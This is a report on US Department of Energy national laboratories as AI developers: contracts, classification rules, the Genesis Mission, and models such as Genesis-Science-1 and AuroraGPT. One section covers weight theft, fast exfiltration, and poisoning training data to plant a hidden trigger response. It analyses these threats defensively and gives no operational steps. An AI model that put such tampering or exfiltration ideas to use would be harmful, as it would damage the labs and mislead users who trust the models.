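# US Department of Energy national laboratories as AI model developers, and their security record

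## How the laboratories work, and what model weights are

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. They grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and their work now ranges from particle physics and battery chemistry to the design of nuclear weapons. Some operate supercomputers that are among the largest in the world. Under the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that began in November 2025, DOE has organised laboratory staff into teams for scientific data, computing infrastructure and AI models. It lists OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and xAI among its partners.

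A trained AI model's weights are stored in a large file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, so the developer of a valuable model needs to guard its weights. The laboratories have guarded nuclear secrets since the 1940s. But *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999), a digest from the American Institute of Physics, reports that a presidential advisory panel concluded that the department had for two decades embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst." The physicist Sidney Drell, who sat on the panel, told senators that the tension between open science and secrecy was real but could be managed with the right structure. It is an open question whether experience with classified science makes the laboratories a safe place to keep valuable weights.

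### Government property, contractor staff

Very few people at a national laboratory work for the government. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) lists about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees that year, though the larger figure includes weapons plants and clean-up sites as well as laboratories. These numbers reflect the management and operating contract, under which the government owns the site and equipment, while a company, university or consortium hires the staff and runs the site.

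The army's Manhattan Engineer District devised this kind of contract to recruit leading scientists and engineers, and Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* page, the government chooses the research objectives and imposes the controls on security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. According to Jefferson Lab, the government itself operates only one of the 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

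The table covers the three weapons laboratories and three large science laboratories, as listed on 7 July 2026 in the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons.

| Laboratory | Overseeing office | Contractor (and its members) | Listed end of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
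| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security (Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M) | October 2028 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security (Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum) | September 2026 |
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (Honeywell) | April 2027 |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne (University of Chicago) | September 2026 |
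| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle (University of Tennessee, Battelle) | March 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | May 2030 |

Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, has a share in the contracts for seven of the sixteen contractor-run laboratories, and the University of California has a share in three.

Federal officials therefore write the security rules, and private employees carry them out. DOE influences its contractors mainly through money. The DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science National Laboratories* page describes a yearly evaluation that sets each contractor's fee and can earn it extra years on the contract. The evaluation covers both scientific output and operational performance, so a contractor has reason to care about security and also about admitting productive outsiders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO),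 which audits for Congress, has long doubted how well DOE supervises its contractors. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) notes that DOE's contract and project management has been on the office's high-risk list since 1990. That list covers fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement in general, so being on it is not evidence that secrets were lost.

### Science laboratories and weapons laboratories

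The Office of Science funds most of DOE's basic research and oversees ten of the laboratories, with a budget of $8.24 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Its laboratories host accelerators, X-ray sources, supercomputers and other machines too expensive for a university to build, which DOE calls user facilities. More than 38,000 researchers use them each year. Researchers submit a proposal to get a fixed allotment of machine time, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science User Facilities* page.

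According to an archived page from 2016, the DOE Office of Science's definition of a user facility required it to admit all interested users "without regard to nationality or institutional affiliation." DOE does check foreign visitors. At Lawrence Berkeley, every foreign visitor must go through DOE processing, but some users from countries on DOE's sensitive-country list may complete their reviews after they have started work (Berkeley Lab, 2026). A facility for open science can reasonably run this way, but anyone who stored a closely held model there would have to add restrictions.

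Congress created NNSA in 1999 as a semi-autonomous body inside DOE. It oversees the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and the plants that make and assemble warheads. Other parts of DOE oversee the remaining four laboratories. The nuclear energy office, for example, oversees Idaho.

Each weapons laboratory employs people on unclassified research and needs computers that outside collaborators can reach. In an undated older bulletin, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced that it would open its unclassified computing centre to foreign nationals from sensitive countries, and that outside users would no longer need a virtual private network (an encrypted tunnel into the laboratory) to reach most of its machines. Livermore may have changed those rules since, but the network that holds a file is still a better guide to how well the file is protected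 than the name of the laboratory.

### How the department keeps secrets

Most classified information in the US government is National Security Information, which officials classify under a presidential order. Nuclear secrets have their own law. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data, and the definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry covers all information on three subjects:

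- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Only DOE can remove information from the Restricted Data category. The department's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010) explains to newly cleared staff that Restricted Data never becomes public automatically after a set number of years.

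The definition of Restricted Data depends on subject matter. A model that cost a hundred million dollars to train on published chemistry contains no Restricted Data, however dangerous or valuable it is, so the rules for nuclear secrets would not apply to it. Officials might have other grounds for controlling it, such as export law or an ordinary classification decision, but they would have to choose to use them.

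To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance, which DOE calls an access authorization. The two main grades are L, which requires the investigation other agencies do for Confidential and Secret information, and Q, which requires the one for Top Secret. DOE considers nuclear information more sensitive than other classified information, so even Restricted Data marked Secret requires a Q, according to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The same page gives the traditional interval between reinvestigations as five years for a Q and ten for an L. The government is replacing those intervals with continuous vetting, in which the FBI notifies the agency of new entries in a cleared person's criminal record.

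The federal government, not the contractor that runs a laboratory, decides who receives a security clearance. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, Sandia submits a request, a federal agency investigates the applicant, and NNSA grants or denies the clearance. Sandia learns the decision but not the reasons. Only US citizens aged 18 or over can apply, which excludes many of the scientists at the open laboratories. To see a particular piece of classified information, a clearance holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that the job at hand requires it.

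The laboratories divide their computers in the same way. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory splits its computing centre into an open facility and a secure one. Most of the open facility's machines are in its collaboration zone, which may hold export-controlled data and most kinds of sensitive unclassified information. A smaller restricted zone may also hold unclassified nuclear information that the law still protects. Classified files are allowed only in the secure facility, which can hold material up to Secret Restricted Data. The secure facility is air-gapped, meaning it has no physical connection to the open one.

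An air gap separates classified machines from the public internet, but the machines can still exchange data with each other. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's user instructions explain how to copy files between classified machines at Livermore and Los Alamos over a dedicated network called SecureNet, with scripts that speed up large transfers. Classified data has to move between sites for three laboratories to work on the same weapons.

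Under these rules, a laboratory could lawfully keep an expensive but unclassified model in the collaboration zone, on machines intended for outside users. The model would go behind the air gap only if someone decided to classify it.

### Weights and checkpoints

An AI model of the kind behind current chatbots is a very long calculation that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights, compares the model's outputs with examples, and measures the error L. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights and η sets the size of the step. After a great many steps, the weights encode what the model has learned.

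The policy research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect model weights and argues that they would be a thief's first target because they combine the results of all the expensive parts of training, including computing, data and engineers' refinements. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND's 2024 estimate was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

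A large training run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and some of them will fail, so engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint often includes the extra data that the training program needs to resume, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. Each checkpoint is another file worth stealing, and one from late in the run is almost as capable as the finished model. By the end, shared storage may hold dozens of them, and any that engineers forget to delete are as useful to a thief as the guarded copies.

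A copy of the weights performs identically to the original. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, points out that a skilled intruder can copy the file without altering it, so the owner may never find out. RAND argues that large files are easier to monitor than small ones, and a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. Size offers less protection at a supercomputing centre, where scientists routinely move terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer two terabytes in less than three minutes.

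To use stolen weights, a thief needs computers powerful enough to run the model, which cost far less than the ones that trained it. He also needs the architecture, the arrangement of the calculation into which the weights fit, though RAND thinks he might infer it from the weights themselves. A stolen model is much closer to being usable than a stolen bomb design, which is worth little without fissile material and the factories to shape it.

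A thief who copies a model's weights does not get the laboratory's supercomputer or the staff who would train the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the staff's know-how as a separate asset, which is harder to secure than a single file because it is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper concedes that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. It also reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Stolen weights therefore lose value quickly, because competitors can match the model's performance with less computing each year.

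None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of such a model serves no purpose. The important decision is whether to publish the weights, and it cannot be reversed once they are public.

### Theft, tampering and leakage

RAND studied the theft of unpublished weights. After a theft, the owner no longer has exclusive control of the model, and the thief can run it without usage limits or monitoring and remove any safeguards the developer trained into it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

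An intruder who can write to the storage system might tamper with a model without copying it, by altering the weights or by adding doctored examples to the training data so that the model learns a wrong answer or a hidden response to some trigger. SecurityWeek gives the example of an attacker who disrupts a factory's production by changing the weights of the model that helps to run it. Open-weight models remain exposed to tampering, since thousands of people may download the altered file and trust it because it carries the laboratory's name. An air gap offers only limited protection, because if staff carry a poisoned dataset across it on approved media, the isolated machine will train on that dataset like any other.

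Language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them in response to the right prompt, so a model trained on secret documents may itself contain secrets. Anyone who stole the model would have unlimited time to extract them. Authorised users could also obtain secrets that their jobs don't require. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared staff receive only the documents they need for their work, and markings on classified documents help staff tell which those are. Training a model on the files of twenty weapons projects blends them into one set of numbers without those markings, so an engineer cleared for one project could get answers drawn from the other nineteen.

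## The programmes: FASST and the Genesis Mission

In 2024 the Biden administration proposed FASST, a programme in which the national laboratories would work together to build large AI models for science and national security. Congress did not pass the bill that would have set it up. In November 2025 the Trump administration revived much of the idea by executive order, as the Genesis Mission, and DOE began awarding money within weeks.

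### FASST and the Department of Energy AI Act

DOE called the 2024 proposal Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology, or FASST. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the aim was to build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems. Researchers, including the 40,000 scientists at the laboratories, would use them to develop foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing, summarises the four pillars of the plan:

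- a repository of "AI-ready" DOE data, both classified and unclassified, for government, industry and scientists;
- new supercomputers and networks, with help from private companies;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI models, including frontier models for science;
- applications of AI in particular scientific fields.

Lockwood was unsure what "AI-ready" meant. In November 2024 he could not give a schedule for FASST because it had no funding, and DOE was still collecting public comments on it.

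Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had tried to supply the funding through the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which they introduced on 10 July 2024. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all, and required at least eight AI centres at the laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. On 21 November the Senate energy committee replaced the whole text with a version that kept the eight centres and a target of 500 new researchers but dropped both sums.

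The bill defined a foundation model more narrowly than most researchers do. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The drafters evidently expected the laboratories to build models that the wrong people could use to do harm.

Their provisions on protecting such models were brief. Within three years, the Secretary of Energy was to develop ways to keep classified national security models "secure, responsibly-managed, and safely implemented", and to ensure that open-science models were released and managed responsibly. A separate clause required strong cybersecurity throughout the programme, but its stated purpose was to protect "collected and analyzed data." Read literally, that covers training data but not the resulting model weights. The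 drafters seem to have thought of models as either open science or classified, and made no separate provision for an unclassified model too valuable to release.

The bill also directed DOE to list AI risks, starting with a model's ability to generate classified information or to help generate information about nuclear weapons. Even a model trained only on published physics might produce a passage about weapon design that counts as Restricted Data.

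The committee's longest addition concerned foreign visitors. It noted that the laboratories had given about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The addition would have required DOE's counterintelligence office to advise a laboratory whenever the office had reason to think that a visitor from one of the most threatening countries posed a risk. The laboratory could have ignored the advice, but the Secretary would have had to tell Congress each quarter how often laboratories did so.

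The bill never became law. It went onto the Senate calendar the day the committee reported it, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), lists no later action and no votes. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Lockwood's notes now include a warning that Genesis has replaced FASST.

### The security clauses of Executive Order 14363

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission and the president's science adviser responsible for coordinating the participating agencies.

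Section 3(a) requires the Secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to include laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud systems capable of training large models, AI agents that can run research workflows, and foundation models for particular scientific fields. It is also to provide access to federal and proprietary datasets, within the limits of classification, privacy and intellectual property law. Under another clause, all of DOE's resources for the mission are to form one "secure, unified platform." The order does not specify how a unified platform should deal with the air gap around the laboratories' classified machines.

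Section 3(b) sets the general security duty. It requires the Secretary to ensure that the platform meets "security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", including "applicable" classification rules, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. The word "applicable" limits the duty considerably, because classification rules would not normally cover a model trained on unclassified data. For such a model, the remaining requirements are the ordinary federal standards for computer systems and whatever the Secretary thinks the mission requires. Because that mission includes competitiveness, the Secretary still has a reason to protect a model that has commercial value but contains no military secrets.

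Section 3(d) gave the Secretary 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to identify the first data and models for the mission and to produce a plan for bringing in datasets from other agencies, universities and companies. The plan had to include "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures." Press reports gave this plan a wider scope than the order does. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, for example, described a cybersecurity strategy to protect the datasets powering the platform. The order requires a plan for bringing in data, of which security is one part. It does not require a security plan for the whole platform or for the models trained on it.

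The firmest language applies to outside partners. Section 5(c)(iii) requires the Secretary to set "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity for non-federal collaborators who use the mission's datasets, models or computers. These collaborators must also comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. Section 5(c)(iv) requires procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for anyone seeking access to the platform. Neither clause has a deadline. Most laboratory staff are also not federal employees, but section 5(c)(iii) probably does not cover them, because both clauses are in a passage about external partners.

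The order never uses the word "weights". Section 5(c)(iii) lists models among the things that collaborators may access, but the order does not distinguish between sending questions to a model and downloading its weights, which are very different kinds of access. It also does not specify which kinds of thieves the platform should be able to withstand, and a system that keeps out ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Finally, the order does not specify who decides whether DOE publishes a model, or what should happen to the checkpoints left over from training.

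It would be reasonable for a document as short as an executive order to leave such details to DOE, but this one also gives the White House little means of checking how the department fills them in. Section 6 lists six subjects for the Secretary's annual report to the president, including the platform's capabilities, user numbers, research results and partnerships, but not security or breaches.

### Awards, partners and projects

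DOE announced its first Genesis funding on 10 December 2025. That day, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told the House science committee that $320 million would go to two programmes, the American Science Cloud and the Transformational Model Consortia, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. The awards were to pay for preparing decades of laboratory data, training new models on it and building the first parts of the shared computing infrastructure. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that most of the money went to national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne for model building.

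By January DOE had also brought in two dozen technology companies, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. One of them, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fell into a dispute with the Department of Defense in late February 2026, and the administration barred its products across the government. By March the Genesis website no longer listed Anthropic as a collaborator, and DOE said it was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the company's technology, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. A laboratory that builds its work on a company's model can evidently lose access to it for reasons unrelated to science or security.

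DOE set up a Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 as a single point of entry for partners, and it had about 70 members by November. Gil puts the industry contribution at $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies are providing computing time and the use of their models, so most of this is probably not cash.

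The order called for at least 20 scientific challenges, and DOE published a list of 26 on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). They include a platform for fusion research and ways to manage the energy use of data centres. The list has since grown to 33, according to the DOE fact sheet *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The fact sheet gives the number of participating agencies as 20, while FedScoop reports around 15.

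In March DOE offered $293 million to teams willing to work on the challenges, and more than 5,000 submissions arrived in six weeks. It chose 278 projects in July. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* gives the breakdown: universities lead 168 of them, DOE's laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. In October the department added 12 large projects and six small ones, and put the total for the first year at 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the department's recent term for what it used to call AI.)

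Few of these projects are likely to produce a model that a foreign government would try hard to steal. A small team receives between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months. Even the larger sum is less than 1 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4, although free computing from partners would make the money go further. The 12 large projects added in October share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Many apply AI to a specific machine or material. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for instance, will build a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of a fusion device, and Lawrence Berkeley will extend an AI assistant for operating particle accelerators to more sites.

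Gil also has larger models in mind. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported that in June he listed the creation of frontier models tailored to science among the ways to judge the mission's progress. Models of that size would have to come mainly from the laboratories' own supercomputers or from the commercial partners. If so, the weights most worth guarding will be in a handful of places, which should make them easier to protect than 297 scattered projects.

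Teams typically keep the rights to their inventions, and the government gets a right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. If the same terms cover trained models, a university or company could own the weights of a model that the government paid for, and might want to publish or sell them.

### The first year and the dispute over money

In November 2026 Gil told FedScoop that the mission was making good progress but that a lack of money was limiting its impact. The White House had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft allowed about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Congress had not passed a final budget when he spoke, so the department was still operating at the previous year's level. Gil also said that preparing datasets for training still required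 a huge amount of work.

Some of the existing money may have come at the expense of other research, though Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis" (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Public budget figures do not settle the question. The Office of Science received $8.24 billion in fiscal year 2024 and about $8.4 billion this year, according to Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*. That increase of roughly $160 million is much smaller than the $613 million in the two main rounds of Genesis funding. The comparison is rough because the awards may run over several years and other parts of DOE are paying for some projects. The nuclear energy office, for example, backs Prometheus, a 32-partner project led by Idaho National Laboratory. The department may also have relabelled AI research that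 it would have funded anyway.

A related complaint concerns science outside DOE. Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million but pointed out that President Trump's budget would cut the National Science Foundation by 55 per cent. The foundation has funded much of the basic research behind today's AI. This complaint is about priorities across the government, so it would apply even if Gil had not moved money within DOE.

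### Deadlines and Gil's statements on security

The order required the dataset plan by 24 March 2026, a working demonstration by 21 August and the first annual report by 24 November. These would show how much progress had been made on the platform and its security, but the order did not require DOE to make any of them public.

It is unclear whether the department finished the dataset plan. In January, FedScoop reported that the March deadline was quickly approaching, but its review of the first year does not mention the plan.

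There is better evidence for the demonstration. FedScoop's review reports that DOE unveiled the platform, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes it in the present tense as a single system that joins supercomputers, experimental facilities and data. But the order specifically called for the Secretary to seek to show an "initial operating capability" on at least one of the national challenges. Whether the unveiled platform meets that test depends on whether scientists can already use it for their work.

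Gil's office issued a progress report and a letter to colleagues for the anniversary, according to Black Engineer. DOE also released its fact sheet on 24 November, the day the annual report to the president was due. The progress report may be a public version of the annual report or unrelated publicity.

Gil has talked about security mainly as a contest between AI systems. In a February interview with FedScoop, he said that everything the mission does has "a red-team, blue-team element", in which one group attacks a system and another defends it. The teams simulate AI-driven attacks and change their defences in response. "We're going to use the most powerful AI network to attack ourselves," he said, adding that they would also use the most powerful AI for defence. He had seen this built into the teams' demonstrations the week before.

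Exercises of this kind are a sensible way to find software flaws before an intruder does. They are less useful against an employee or visiting scientist who already has permission to read the files, which is the problem counterintelligence deals with. The article's only remark on counterintelligence is the reporter's own statement that the teams were thinking about security broadly, "from information sharing to counterintelligence."

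At the December hearing, House committee members asked about adversaries who might reverse-engineer the mission's models. Gil promised "a tremendous amount" of effort to protect them, but added that the country's success would depend on its ability to "execute and run faster", according to FedScoop. He said the only way he could see the mission failing was by not moving fast enough. A stolen model that helps with weapons remains dangerous even after its owner has built a better one, though Gil has a point that speed matters, since a theft does less harm to a developer who stays well ahead.

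Gil also told the committee that some Genesis models would be open-weight and others classified and handled much like sensitive data. An unclassified model that DOE would rather not publish fits neither description. It is protected only by the general duty in section 3(b) and whatever rules the department writes for its collaborators.

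## Genesis-Science-1 and other models the laboratories train

The Genesis Mission's first open-weight model will come from Arcee AI, a private San Francisco company founded in 2023. DOE and Arcee announced the model, Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), on 22 July 2026. GS1 is a language model for scientific research. On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a wider programme whose first model is GS1. The laboratories also train their own models, including Argonne's AuroraGPT.

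### Who trains Genesis-Science-1

GS1 will have roughly a trillion parameters (weights), according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), and the company is building it on the next generation of its Trinity models. The largest current one, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Trinity Large uses 4 of its 256 experts for each token, so only about 13 billion parameters are active at a time, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. This makes the model much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

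Arcee AI does nearly all the development of Genesis-Science-1. According to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company obtains the computers, prepares the data, trains the model and releases it. The laboratories supply data and software, choose realistic research tasks and judge whether the model's results are sound.

Neither partner named a training site in the announcements. The Decoder reports that Arcee used clusters from Prime Intellect, a computing provider, for Trinity Large, so it may well use a commercial data centre again. In that case Arcee would hold the weights until release, and the security of the laboratories' own computers would hardly affect them.

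DOE wants open weights for practical reasons. DOE's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to keep one version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it on its own machines. A company that has a dispute with the government, as Anthropic did in early 2026, cannot withdraw a model that the laboratories have already downloaded. A second American open-weight company, Reflection AI, will also provide models at the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

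Arcee raised at least $150 million from private investors in September. *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that part of the money will go towards expanding the company's partnership with DOE.

Arcee promised to release GS1, along with a technical report and public demonstrations, before the end of 2026. It apparently had not done so by mid-November, when its home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, still listed the model only as an announcement. FedScoop's November review of the mission's first year does not mention GS1.

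### Data and tasks from outside contributors

Arcee will train GS1 partly on reconstructions of real research jobs, which it calls workbenches. A workbench might contain an old Fortran program and the logs and error messages from a simulation that stopped partway through, and the model has to finish the job with the tools provided. Some of this training will use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program called a verifier scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

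DOE is asking universities, companies, nonprofits and laboratories to contribute material through a website that Argonne hosts. The site lists two tracks for 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). The first is for text, code and documentation for the early stages of training, with applications due on 14 August and delivery by 28 August. The second is for worked examples, reinforcement-learning tasks, verifiers and tests, with applications due on 25 August and delivery by 14 September. DOE expects to set new deadlines every three months.

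Each application has to pass five review gates:

- scientific fit;
- rights and handling;
- expert and evaluation readiness;
- technical integration;
- final programme selection.

DOE runs the review with advice from universities, laboratories and companies. Applicants submit only a description of their material and the terms on which others may use it. This protects contributors with sensitive data, but reviewers must first judge a dataset from its owner's description. In the first round, the delivery deadline came only two weeks after the application deadline, which left little time to inspect the data itself.

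None of the five gates is specifically about security. Reviewers may check for malicious material under technical integration, but DOE's page lists the gates without explaining what happens at each one. Material from the laboratories must also pass the department's release review, which presumably establishes whether DOE may publish the information. A dataset that someone had tampered with could still pass that review.

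Organisations that want to contribute a whole model email DOE instead of using the form. The department asks that such models have "transparent provenance", meaning a clear record of their origin and training.

### Models that the laboratories train themselves

Argonne named AuroraGPT after Aurora, its exascale supercomputer. Early press coverage, such as TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, described a trillion-parameter model called ScienceGPT, but the models Argonne has since described are more than a hundred times smaller. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) presents the work as an internal project, which Argonne funds from its discretionary research money. According to Argonne's *Project Overview*, the laboratory plans to train a series of models, each with more parameters or more data than the last, and to use the results from one to design the next.

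The team took the design of Meta's Llama 3 and resized its inner layers to suit Aurora's processors, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*. It trained a 7-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion tokens. Slides from a talk, also titled *AuroraGPT*, show that this run used 64 of Aurora's nodes, the linked computers that make up the machine, and that the team trained a 2-billion-parameter version on 7 trillion tokens with up to 520 nodes.

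Much of AuroraGPT's training data is public. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) lists scientific journals, medical literature, government archives and Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, papers and books. Since May 2026 Argonne has offered AuroraGPT to outside researchers through an online service, alongside open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026). Anyone can download those open models, and some are probably stronger than AuroraGPT, so a thief would have little reason to steal AuroraGPT's weights.

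Not all of Argonne's models produce text. *AERIS* (2025) describes one that the laboratory trained on Aurora to make predictions about the Earth system.

ModCon, the consortium that builds models for the Genesis Mission, includes all 17 laboratories as well as companies and universities. Its director is Rick Stevens of Argonne, whom the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility also lists as the leader of AuroraGPT. The Department of Energy's presentation *ModCon* (2026) names 16 early model teams, most of them with a narrow subject such as the power grid, magnetic fusion or critical minerals. Central teams give them shared software, data standards and evaluations, and one central team works on AI security and safety. The presentation gives no parameter counts, dataset sizes or computing budgets for the 16 projects.

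ModCon's first public release came in October 2026. It was a package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools rather than a trained model, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

### How far the laboratories are from the frontier

The laboratories are not frontier developers today, if that means organisations that train the most capable general models. The amount of computing they have used makes this fairly clear. A common approximation for the computation in a training run is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate how to adjust the weights.

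The table applies this formula to published figures. It includes two of the Mula models, which Intel engineers trained on Aurora to test their software (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*).

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | Argonne | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
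| AuroraGPT-2B | Argonne | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
| Mula-7B-A1B | Intel | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| Mula-220B-A10B | Intel | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Trinity Large took about 16 times as much computing as either AuroraGPT model, but it was still cheap by commercial standards. Arcee spent about $20 million on its entire 2025 range, including salaries, according to Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost nearly four times as much. The leading companies generally do not publish the training compute of their current models, so a direct comparison with those models is not possible.

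Benchmark results also suggest that these models trail the leading ones. On one test of agent tasks, the reasoning version of Trinity Large scored 91.9 against 93.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder reports. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 76.3 against 89.2, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Mula-7B-A1B answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25. AuroraGPT-7B used nearly three times as much computing as Mula-7B-A1B and may do somewhat better, but it would still be far behind the leading models.

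GS1 could narrow the gap. Arcee has not published GS1's active parameters or token count. If GS1 activates the same share of its parameters as Trinity Large and trains on as many tokens, its training will take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times as many as Trinity Large's. But Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Garfinkle that the company was trying to catch up with GLM Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, and that closed American models were far ahead. Either way, Arcee would deserve most of the credit for training GS1.

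Aurora is powerful enough to train much larger models. It has 10,624 nodes with six graphics processors each, and *AERIS* gives each processor's peak speed as 458 trillion operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. At a fifth of that peak, the whole machine could repeat the training of Trinity Large in less than three days. This estimate is optimistic because software becomes harder to run efficiently as the number of processors grows. But Vooturi and colleagues kept about 90 per cent efficiency when they expanded a training run from 384 processor tiles to 12,288, nearly a tenth of the machine.

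The largest AuroraGPT run in the slides used about 5 per cent of Aurora's nodes. To train a frontier model there, DOE would have to take most of the machine away from other scientists for weeks or months. DOE could make that decision fairly quickly, and a laboratory would then hold model weights far more valuable than any it has trained so far.

### Security for weights that will be published

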